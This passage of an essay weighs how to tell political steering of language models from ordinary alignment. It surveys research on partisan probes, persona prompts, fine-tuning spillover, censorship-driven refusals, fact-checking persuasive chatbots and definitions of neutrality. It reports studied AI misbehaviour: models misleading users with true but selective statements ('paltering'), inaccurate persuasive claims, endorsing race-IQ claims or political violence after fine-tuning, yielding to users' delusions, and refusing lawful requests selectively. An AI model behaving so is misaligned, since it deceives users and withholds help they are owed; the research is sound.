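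Training seems to have weakened the connection rather than cut it, because Tam's earlier work produced partisan text from the same Instruct model by pushing along the whole direction $\omega$. Trained neutrality of this kind can therefore be undone. These findings also come from one fairly small model, and other developers' training may work differently.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) also reports evidence that partisan structure comes from pretraining. It measures the probability a model assigns to the words of different parties, and finds that the unequal treatment begins in pretraining and hardly changes with instruction-tuning. If so, finding partisan structure inside a model is not evidence that anyone steered it.

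### Narrowing the spread and moving the average

Tam's result suggests a possible way to distinguish political steering from ordinary alignment work. Alignment training reduced the spread of the model's answers by making them depend less on the leaning of the question, while the manifesto training shifted their average towards one side. Training can produce either change without the other.

In practice, training pulls answers towards a target, and the target has to be somewhere. Suppose that training moves every partisan score part of the way to a centre that the developer has picked:

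$$
s' = c + k\,(s - c)
$$

Here $s$ is the score before training, $s'$ is the score after it, $c$ is the chosen centre, and $k$, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the original distance from $c$ that remains. The standard deviation shrinks to $k$ times its old value, wherever $c$ is. The average moves from $\mu$ to $c + k(\mu - c)$.

If an imaginary model has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.235, and $k$ is 0.3 (about the narrowing Tam measured), the standard deviation falls to 0.07 whichever centre the developer picks. The average stays at 0.1 if the centre is 0.1, but rises to 0.73 if the centre is 1, far out on the Republican side. Someone who looked only at the spread could not tell the balanced model from the partisan one.

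So an inspector has to look at the centre, but can't tell from the numbers where it should be. The Instruct model's average of 0.169 is on the Republican side of zero and further from zero than the base model's, yet Tam judged its text to be neutral. Tam traced 0.114 of that figure to a constant that reflects where congressional tweets fall on the scale. Active features contributed 0.041, mostly from one that responds to formal writing with numbered points, a style that happened to be more common in the Republicans' tweets. The position of zero depends on the tweets and the probe, so there is no particular reason to treat zero as the fair position.

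Aiming for the political centre would be a choice even if everyone agreed where the centre was. Tam's scale runs between the two main American parties, and a model halfway between them leaves out people who agree with neither. Its midpoint on health insurance would also be unusual in a country where all the large parties support universal coverage. And a campaigner on either side of the abortion debate could object that a list of arguments treats a basic right as an open question. A developer can still have good reasons for choosing that kind of answer, but they depend on what people deserve from a model, which Tam's measurements can't establish.

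The spread is still worth reporting, because an average can hide it. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) applies the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable, to 28 models from eight providers. It maps the views each model would express, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. Many of the models leaned economically left and socially liberal by default, but they differed a good deal in the range of views they would express. DeepSeek's models were very restrictive, while Google's Gemini models had the widest range.

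### How far a prompt can move a model

Tam's prompts carried no instructions about what to believe, but an operator can add them. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such instructions make. They wrote 12 system prompts, each about a paragraph long, that gave the model political personas ranging from moderate to extreme. In May 2026 they put 70 political statements to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. Each model responded to every statement ten times under each persona and ten times with no persona, for a total of 63,700 answers.

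The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. The researchers say the persona's shares are high partly because they designed the personas to cover the whole political range. They also mention an earlier audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, in which the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Such shares depend on what the experimenter varies. The more useful result is that all seven models' answers shifted with the persona, by averages ranging from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2 on scales of 0 to 100.

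The distance a model moves is a poor measure of how hard somebody pushed it, because it also depends on where the model started. In the audit, the models moved further under the extreme right-wing economic persona (52 points) than under the left-wing one (38 points), yet they ended up closer to the left-wing extreme than to the right-wing one. Six of the seven started left of centre on both scales, so they had further to move to the right, which is also how Weeber and colleagues explained their training results. The larger shift therefore doesn't show that the models are easier to push right.

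The audit lets a judge distinguish a model's default position from the range of positions it can reach. Whoever writes the system prompt can change the default, and even a thorough inspection of the training would not reveal this kind of steering. The range is harder to change, and Bućan and colleagues consider limits on it the more serious problem because prompting cannot remove them.

A narrow range is hard to interpret, though, because the model may be consistent on principle, it may refuse too much, or a censor's filter may be blocking some of its answers. A wide range might mean that a model can represent many outlooks fairly, or only that it goes along with whatever it is told. The format probably also exaggerates how much the models' answers move, because they had to choose one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and could not give balanced lists like those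 Tam's Instruct model produced.

### Spillover into other subjects

Political training might be detectable through changes in a model's answers on subjects the training didn't cover, and there is now good evidence that such changes occur. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced versions of 200 questions and answers about economics. The answers were in dry academic prose, did not name parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

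The left-leaning version moved the model's answers to the left on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects absent from the training, by an average of 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning version moved them 0.186 to the right. The right-trained models sometimes endorsed claims about race and IQ, and the left-trained one made a case for political violence when asked for the best argument for it. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point, so ordinary checks of a model's abilities would not have detected these changes.

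Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, investigated how training a model on one political topic shifts its answers on others. They trained left- and right-leaning versions of four open models on each of six topics, including immigration, and identified which neurons, the small computing units inside a model, behaved differently. Some differed on all six topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these "general political neurons" from a right-trained model into the original model, its answers moved right on all the topics.

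Spillover also occurs after nonpolitical training, so it is not the measurable difference the judge was hoping for. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. The model became more credulous about alternative medicine, parenting and architecture, and it pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to support particular sports teams changed its answers to political questions, but not clearly toward the left or right. An investigator who found that a model's politics had shifted could not conclude that anyone had given it political training.

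Balanced training also had effects beyond the topic it covered. The models that Graham and colleagues trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. The developer of such a model might have been trying to be fair, so an inspector who took any political shift as proof of steering could accuse them wrongly.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a careful developer can reduce the spillover. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by 20% on average by freezing the general political neurons during training. Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, which removed most of the effect of the right-leaning training and left a significant shift in only two of ten subject areas. The left-leaning training kept about half its effect, which still showed in all ten areas.

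Some training leaves a more direct trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal states before and after training on a single narrow subject, as the models processed unrelated web text. The differences alone often revealed the subject. An AI agent with access to them identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the test models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

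This comes closest to the forensic test a judge would want, and it might expose a crude late addition, such as a batch of one-party answers about immigration. It requires copies of the model from before and after the change, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems. The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, and broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Even a clear trace would only reveal the subject of the training, such as explosives or immigration, and not what the developer had taught the model to say about it.

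### The four test cases

The training looks the same in all four cases. The developer marks the wanted answer, whether a refusal, a correction or a party's argument, as better than the alternative. Nothing in these experiments suggests how an inspector could tell the cases apart without the text, using only the labels and the resulting changes in the model's weights. However, none of the experiments trained a single model on all four, so there may be a difference they were not designed to find.

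In the Tiananmen case, an investigator can learn more by comparing requests than by looking inside the model. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, the United States and an invented place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution can't explain this gap, because an overcautious model would refuse all three versions alike. The researchers could not tell which stage of development produced the gap, but anyone who can question a model can check whether the gap exists.

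The same swap would be a useful test of refusals about bombs, since a refusal meant to prevent injuries should not depend on which city the user names. The swap shows which content the model refuses, so it is a different test from inspecting the method. It would also miss a refusal that applied equally to every government. A model that refused to discuss any government's massacres would pass, even though it would still withhold information about Tiananmen.

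The climate and immigration cases are harder to tell apart from the model's internals, since either kind of training could affect the model's answers on other subjects. If the developer kept its training pairs, an inspector who read them would quickly see that one set rewards agreement with a scientific finding and the other rewards agreement with a party's platform. The inspector would still need to know something about the climate to call the first a correction and the second a slant.

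## Truth and harm as the dividing line

An inspector who knows some climate science can tell which training pairs correct an error. This suggests a rule that ordinary alignment makes a model accurate and stops it causing harm, while political steering goes beyond those aims or works against them. Developers describe their work in similar terms. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their documents, finds the same three stated aims throughout: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

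The rule would settle arguments only if people who disagree about politics could agree on what is true and what is harmful. Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, thinks truth and harmlessness already favour one side.

### Why Hagendorff expects an aligned model to lean left

The argument of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* runs roughly as follows:

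1. Alignment means training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment, exclusion and unfair treatment, which progressives care about most.
3. In practice, honesty means following the best evidence or the consensus of experts. This conflicts with views such as climate denial and doubts about vaccines, which are more common on the far right.
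4. A model that is both harmless and honest must therefore lean left.
5. Anyone who calls this lean a bias and wants to remove it is asking for a less harmless or less honest model, and so is arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff has companies in mind as well as researchers. Meta said in 2025 that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove bias from its own. xAI presented its Grok model as an "anti-woke" alternative. Hagendorff thinks these efforts conflict with alignment, because real neutrality would mean indifference to harm.

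If the argument is sound, conservatives have little reason to accept truth and harm as a test, since ordinary alignment would always favour their opponents. Step 3 holds for some claims. For example, a model that gave equal weight to the view that vaccines don't work might look more balanced, but it would mislead its users.

Nobody seems to have published a reply that names Hagendorff's paper. But several studies bear on its premises, and some of the premises look weak even without that evidence.

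Hagendorff's evidence about left and right is selective. The cited research links liberals with openness, flexible thinking and reflective reasoning, conservatives with rigidity and manipulativeness, and left-led governments with lower military spending, less inequality and better public health. Nearly every comparison favours the left. The list leaves out economic growth, crime, and the famines and political killings under communist governments, all of which a conservative would want to count. Some comparisons also assume that the outcome associated with the left is less harmful. Lower military spending, for example, reduces harm only if it doesn't invite an attack. Even if all the averages are correct, they describe people and governments rather than policies, so knowing that liberals are more open on average doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular tax would do harm.

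The choice of values is also open to question. Hagendorff draws on psychological research in which liberals rely mainly on harm and fairness in moral judgements, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. He observes that developers' guidelines leave out the conservative values, and accepts that a "right-wing alignment" could include them. But then the lean depends on which values developers choose, which is the normative problem again, and "inevitable" is too strong a word for it.

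People on the right also appeal to harm. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a person, and some supporters of strict border controls say immigration hurts low-paid workers. Both sides of these disputes care about harm but disagree about who suffers it. Developers also use the word very broadly. *Decoding Alignment* lists preventing chemical and biological weapons misuse under harmlessness, along with promoting politeness and "representation". Almost everyone supports the first aim, while political parties argue about the last, and a developer could pursue either without the other.

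### Whether aligned models do lean left

Hagendorff believes that developers introduce the lean after pretraining, when they train a model to be harmless and honest. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes it instead to the training text, much of which comes from Western online sources. The second explanation fits the Olmo 3 base model, which leaned the same way before any alignment training. Any part of the lean that comes from pretraining cannot be a side effect of training the model to be harmless.

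The lean also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 clustered left of the parliament's centre, and most agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones.

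Barmettler then gave flagship models a short official summary of each proposal in 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. Eight models answered often enough for comparison. On the questionnaire, they had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points.

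The two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two. Barmettler argues that this affects the size of the change but not its direction. The models may also have memorized some of the results from their training text, since GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 97.9% of the referendums. Still, if honesty and harmlessness forced a model to the left, the effect should appear on real proposals as well as in questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds a left-libertarian tendency in larger models but does not treat it as proof of a stable ideology.

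### Training a model on facts alone

Most alignment data mixes truthfulness with politeness and safety, so a finished model's political lean is not enough to tell which aim produced it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate truthfulness in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, the scoring models in RLHF, on facts instead of raters' choices. These were Pythia models of three sizes, trained to score true statements above false ones.

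The facts came from four data sets. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, FEVER has claims about entities in Wikipedia, and SciQ covers science. The researchers made the fourth set by having other language models write 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods. They searched all four for political content, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training.

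They then had the trained models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. The left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four data sets. The gap usually grew with model size. Reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences also leaned left.

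Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause. To check whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared phrasing, they trained a much simpler model that looked only at short sequences of words. The simpler model reproduced the lean for the 4,000 generated statements but not clearly for the other three sets. They also warn that their models may have learned quirks of the data sets rather than truth. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, which could have introduced a slant.

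Hagendorff cites this study as evidence that more truthful models lean further left, and suggests that the scientific consensus on climate and public health explains the result. The breakdown by topic does not fit this explanation well. In the models trained on facts, the left lean was not significantly stronger than the baseline on climate change, but it was much stronger on labour unions, a subject that a science quiz hardly covers. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

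The Pythia models were small even by 2024 standards. Later research has mostly tested finished models, and such tests cannot show whether truthfulness training caused a political lean. Findings on model size also conflict. *Large Means Left* (2025) again found larger models further to the left, but Barmettler cites a 2026 study in which a model's size did not predict its political position.

### Settled facts, disputed facts and values

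Step 3 of Hagendorff's argument concerns facts, while the lean in step 4 includes policies. To see what is missing between them, it helps to separate three kinds of claim that come up in arguments about climate change:

- **A settled fact:** human activity is warming the climate. Several independent lines of evidence support this, and nearly all specialists accept it.
- **A disputed fact:** a certain carbon tax would reduce employment. This is either true or false, but competent economists can disagree about which.
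- **A value judgement:** people alive today should pay higher prices to protect people who will be alive in 2100. No measurement could settle this.

An accurate model should state the settled fact. On employment, it should give the range of estimates and say how uncertain they are. Accuracy does not determine what the model should say about the duty to future generations, although the model can correct false claims people use in arguing about it.

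A voter can accept that humans are warming the climate and oppose a carbon tax without contradicting climate science, so an honest model doesn't have to support the tax. Hagendorff's argument doesn't show otherwise, but it does show why a model that sticks to settled facts will sometimes annoy one party more than another, which a developer has no reason to apologise for.

Somebody still has to decide which facts are settled, and expert opinion can change. Fulay and colleagues point out that any factual question can become political, as climate change did. But a dispute among voters is not evidence of a dispute among specialists, and a truth test depends only on whether a claim is well supported, not on whether it is politically controversial.

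### How an answer can mislead with true sentences

Suppose that immigrants in an imaginary country paid 900 million dollars in taxes last year and used 700 million dollars' worth of public services, divided between two levels of government:

| Millions of dollars | National government | Local governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes from immigrants | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Services for immigrants | 200 | 500 | 700 |
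| Balance | +500 | −300 | +200 |

A user asks whether immigrants cost taxpayers money. One model replies that immigrants paid 900 million in taxes and used only 700 million in services. Another replies that local governments spent 500 million on services for immigrants and got back only 200 million in taxes. Both answers are true, and a fact-checker who checked each sentence would pass both. But someone who reads only the second will probably conclude, wrongly, that immigrants are a net cost to the country, and someone who reads only the first may not realise that local governments are losing money.

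The truth test could be extended to cover this by having a judge ask whether a reader would come away with a true belief about the question, rather than whether each sentence is true. The second answer would then fail if the user meant the country as a whole, and the first would fail if the user meant the town budget. This works here because there are only a few numbers, and a good answer could include them all. A real answer about immigration has to select from thousands of facts about wages, housing, crime, culture and the immigrants' own lives, and deciding which ones matter is partly a value judgement.

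For this reason, Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that accuracy is not a sufficient standard. He also warns against treating any change in users' opinions as a sign of bias. Good evidence ought to change people's minds, and a model trained to leave everyone's opinion unchanged might withhold important information.

Emphasis can mislead without leaving anything out. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of saying that an audience liked a speech and that the speech contained controversial claims. Whichever point comes second leaves the stronger impression. Either order is defensible, so one answer is little evidence of a slant. But a model that always ends on the criticism for one party's speeches does have a slant, and comparing many answers could reveal it.

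Preference training may make selective truth-telling more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much several kinds of misleading statement harmed users before and after RLHF. One kind, paltering, misleads people with statements that are literally true. Its estimated harm rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale, making it the most harmful kind measured. The experiment was not about politics, but it shows that training on ratings does not reliably encourage candour.

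### What chatbots said when told to persuade

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 measured how accurate chatbots were and how far they changed people's minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots campaigned for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for or against legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts. The researchers told the American chatbots to be respectful and rely on facts. Another AI model, with internet access, then rated the accuracy of their statements from 0 to 100.

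The chatbot supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on accuracy than the one supporting Kamala Harris. The right-leaning candidates' chatbots were also less accurate in Canada and Poland, but only by about 3 to 6 points. On psychedelics, the two sides did not differ significantly. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* says the gap between candidates may exist because right-leaning politicians and members of the public tend to share more inaccurate information online. A model that learned the arguments for a candidate from such text would have learned the errors too.

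Two checks by Lin and colleagues give some evidence that the model doing the rating was not biased. They compared its ratings of 207 news articles with those of professional fact-checkers and found that it agreed with the fact-checkers better than they agreed with one another. They also showed 80 of its evaluations to a group of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every one, although people who read a confident evaluation may be inclined to go along with it.

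It is harder to tell what the ratings measured. In the study's published peer reviews, filed under its earlier title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee asked whether the claim that Trump did "an effective job" of managing COVID can be fact-checked or is a matter of opinion. In one example the researchers printed, the rating model gave 100 out of 100 for accuracy to a paragraph that cited polling data and then called Harris a compelling choice for people who want honest leadership. That score covered both the polling data, which can be true or false, and the recommendation, which is a value judgement.

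Accuracy also did not predict which chatbot would be more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, while Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. Someone judging by accuracy alone would criticise the pro-Trump chatbot and approve of the pro-Harris one, even though the researchers had instructed both to campaign.

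*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. Models were most persuasive when the researchers asked them to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but some then made more mistakes. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others.

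The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell a little further but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Fact-checking would therefore catch some persuasive chatbots, mainly those run carelessly, but a more careful campaign could probably persuade about as many people with accurate claims.

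The best evidence for a truth test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The two sides were about equally effective. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them raised it by only 4.6.

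The instruction was the same for both sides and did not identify which theories were false, yet it favoured the truth. Supporters of opposing parties could accept such a rule in advance. But the model still persuaded people 4.6 points towards theories that were mostly false, even though only 5.9% of its checkable claims for them were now clearly false. Some of that effect may come from the remaining falsehoods, and some from the model's selection of true statements. Such a rule is also unusually well suited to conspiracy theories, because they usually concern what happened. The experiment provides no evidence that it would help with a question about what a country ought to do.

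### Applying truth and harm to the four cases

A model's refusal to give bomb-making instructions clearly counts as ordinary alignment work if the dividing line is harm, because the refusal helps prevent deaths and injuries, an aim that opposing parties share. Truth can't be the basis for classifying this refusal, because accurate instructions are the dangerous ones.

In the climate case, truth is a sufficient defence as long as the model corrects only the denial. If it also recommends a carbon tax, the evidence for warming doesn't support that recommendation, and the developer needs another defence for it. There is also a practical reason to stop at the fact. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct Americans' mistaken beliefs about economic policy. The corrections were 28% less effective when a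 short message had told participants that the model was biased against their party. The researchers wrote the message, and it did not depend on what the model said, but a model that volunteers political opinions makes such an accusation easier to believe.

A fact-checker would find no false statement in the Tiananmen refusal. It leaves the user without a true answer, but so does a refusal to explain bomb-making. Unlike the bomb-making refusal, though, it protects no one from injury. A censor may reply that discussing the killings threatens social order. But if harm includes anything a government considers a threat to order, the harm test will approve every refusal a government asks for. A usable test has to limit harm to injuries that people of different politics would recognise, and require some evidence that the answer would contribute to them. The Tiananmen refusal fails that test because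 it withholds a well-documented fact and prevents no such injury.

In the immigration case, the model fails the truth test if it invents crime figures or presents a disputed estimate of the effect on wages as settled. But a careful model might use only accurate figures, admit where economists disagree, and still conclude that the country should adopt the party's policy. That conclusion is a value judgement, so fact-checking can't refute it. Harm doesn't settle the matter either, because each party can name people whom the other's policy would hurt. A critic could still object that the model gave only one side in reply to a neutral question, but that objection is about balance rather than accuracy.

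## Neutrality between viewpoints as the dividing line

If a model answers a neutral question with only one party's case, one objection is that it leaves out the other parties' cases. This suggests classifying a change to a model as political steering when it makes the model treat rival political viewpoints unequally. Supporters of opposing parties could in principle apply this rule and reach the same verdict.

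People who want to use neutrality as the dividing line would first have to agree on what equal treatment means. Political philosophers have mostly studied this as a question of whether the state may favour some citizens' ideas of a good life over others'.

### Neutral aims, effects and treatment

The American philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1993 that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is someone's whole view of what is right and good in life, such as a religion. Rawls's definition describes neutrality of aim, which depends on what someone is trying to do, while neutrality of effect depends on whether one side ends up better off. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) start from this definition and apply it to AI developers.

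Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise research on rent control as accurately as possible, and many people who read the summaries turn against rent control. The developer was neutral in aim but not in effect. Rawls accepted such results when states produced them. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he thought that neutrality of effect was impossible and that trying to counteract such effects was futile, since schools and other institutions inevitably influence what people come to believe.

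*Liberal Neutrality* (Alan Patten, 2012) argues that neither neutrality of aim nor neutrality of effect works well as a test. Neutrality of aim allows too much. Legislators might establish a state church only because they expect it to make citizens respect the government, without any view on whether its teachings are true. Similarly, a company might make its model praise the governing party to win government contracts, without caring whether the party succeeds. Neutrality of effect rules out too much, because almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others. Even basic freedoms are bad for a way of life that people would leave if they could.

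Patten proposes a third version, neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives to each side. In one of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Nearly everyone wants to play softball, and the few cricketers can't find enough players for a game, but the authority has treated both groups equally by giving them the same right to the field. For a language model, this would mean making the case for more immigration, when asked, as fully and carefully as the case for less, even if readers find one more convincing. Some developers test their models for something close to this.

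Patten's argument is about governments, and he says private individuals do not have the same reason to be neutral. Newspapers openly support parties, and an AI company might claim the same freedom. Failing a neutrality test therefore doesn't prove that a company did anything wrong, but the test could still identify political steering.

### Which kinds of neutrality are impossible

Fisher and colleagues give several arguments that full political neutrality is impossible. Most of them apply to neutrality of effect but not to neutrality of aim.

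Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so a neutral model already disagrees with anyone who rejects them. Patten accepts this about states but denies that it makes neutrality incoherent, because people often have non-neutral reasons for staying neutral. In his example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden. A developer who values tolerance can likewise avoid favouring any of the parties that accept it. The intolerant will still do worse, so the developer does not achieve strict neutrality of effect, and neutrality of aim covers only the parties that accept tolerance.

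Another reason is that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderates hold political positions too. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, illustrates a similar problem with numbers. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, that policy gives the third everything they want and the others a compromise, and no amount is equally far from all three.

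This means that choosing a middle position is not neutral. A developer who trains a model to recommend a middling level of immigration is favouring moderates, in aim as well as effect. But a model does not have to recommend a level. It can describe the cases for −4, 1 and 6 in one answer, which a state can't do when it sets a single policy. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by providing an absurd amount, such as 1,000. Its distances from the three positions would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, which are nearly equal in proportion, but nobody would want the result. A model that refuses to discuss politics is neutral in much the same way.

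Staying silent can also favour the stronger side. Iwasa discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which a father's two children are quarrelling. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally, so his aim can be neutral even though the effect is not. Raz concluded that neutrality is different from fairness, and that a neutral act can be unfair. Someone who accepts this might still use neutrality to detect steering, but would not assume that a neutral model is a good one.

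Fisher and colleagues also say that consequences are too uncertain for anyone to judge whether an action was neutral in effect. Better experiments could reduce that uncertainty, but Raz found a problem that more data would not solve. An effect is a difference from some baseline, and people can disagree about the baseline. In his example, Uruguay has no dealings with either side in a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Suppose Uruguay could supply a commodity that only one of them is short of. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to be neutral, yet most people would say that starting to supply one side during a war breaks neutrality. A language model's effect could be measured against its previous version, a rival product, or what users would have read without it, and the same model might help the left by one baseline and the right by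 another.

Neutrality of effect may be achievable for a single measurable outcome, but it would be a bad goal. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment in which conversations with several chatbots raised people's support for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. A developer could adjust a model until such shifts disappeared, but this would produce the kind of model Stray warns against, one that hides evidence.

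Outsiders can't see whether someone's aim is neutral. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's true intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that state officials may have several motives at once, so some philosophers judge the reasons officials give in public instead. A neutral aim is therefore hard to prove, even if someone has one.

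The remaining reasons are technical. Training data and human raters have biases, often unintended, and a model's answers vary at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer. These are failures of treatment or effect, and a developer can have a neutral aim despite them. None of the reasons shows that developers inevitably try to help one side.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

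Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues take this as a reason to approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do so. In their notation, $M$ is a model, $x$ is a request and $M(x)$ is the model's reply.

| Applies to | Approximation | Formal definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | $M(x) = \varnothing$ | The model gives no answer. |
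| One answer | Avoidance | $\mathrm{dist}(M(x), \{y^\star\}) > k$ | The reply differs in meaning from the direct answer $y^\star$ by more than a chosen amount $k$. |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | $M(x) = \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{m}$ | The model gives all $m$ reasonable viewpoints. |
| One answer | Output transparency | $M(x) = \{y_i, b(i)\}$ | The answer $y_i$ has bias $i$ and comes with a description of it, $b(i)$. |
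| One model | Uniform neutrality | $M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$ | Answers are alike whichever details, $K$ or $L$, describe the user or topic. |
| One model | Reflective neutrality | $\forall U_j,\ \text{use } M_j$ | Each user with bias $j$ gets a model with the same bias. |
| One model | System transparency | $M_i, B(i)$ | A model with bias $i$ comes with a description of it, $B(i)$. |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | $\mathrm{Var}(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n}) > k$ | The answers of the $n$ available models vary by more than a chosen amount $k$. |

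A single model cannot satisfy all eight. Uniform neutrality requires the same answer for a socialist and a conservative, while reflective neutrality requires different ones. Covering more viewpoints can also make a model less neutral in other respects. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which a score for the range of viewpoints covered had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. Dai and Xiao would keep conflicting measures because each captures part of what some people mean by neutrality. That is good advice for researchers who want a full description of a model, but it creates a risk for a judge, because a developer accused of steering can choose whichever measure its model passes.

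Refusal seems the simplest way to be neutral, and users can easily understand it, but it leaves them without help. Fisher and colleagues warn that it could stop members of a minority from learning their rights. The formal definition covers only one request at a time, so a model that refuses to criticise one party's leader meets the definition even if it readily criticises the other party's leader. Fisher and colleagues recognise that one-sided refusals make a model biased as a whole, and a judge can only find them by comparing the model's responses to different requests.

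**Uniform neutrality** requires a model to treat comparable users and topics alike. If someone asks where to register to vote, the model should be equally informative whether the user lives in a conservative state or a liberal one. If it expresses a certain feeling about Donald Trump, it should express a similar one about Barack Obama. A model that praised both men excessively would pass, so each answer can still be biased. Somebody also has to decide which topics are comparable. If one of two rival politicians has a fraud conviction and the other doesn't, accurate answers about them will differ, and a judge who looked only for similar answers would call the accurate model biased.

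**Reasonable pluralism** means giving every reasonable view in the same answer. It is the most informative of the approximations, but the answers tend to be long, and giving weak views as much space as strong ones can mislead. Fisher and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in early 2025 did this with political opinions. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of such questions, while DeepSeek's R1 did so on 69.1% and took a side on 20.8%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement with its labels, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

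**Neutrality through diversity** applies to the whole market, as with a city whose newspapers disagree. A partisan model can make the market more neutral if users know its bias and can find other models. Variance is a weak measure of this diversity. If four models each score −1 for a left-wing answer or +1 for a right-wing one, the variance is 1 when they split two and two and 0.75 when they split three and one, so the lopsided market also passes a threshold of 0.5. The formula also ignores how many people use each model. Even a balanced market wouldn't show that developers had left their models unsteered, because they could have steered them in opposite directions.

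### Maximum equal approval

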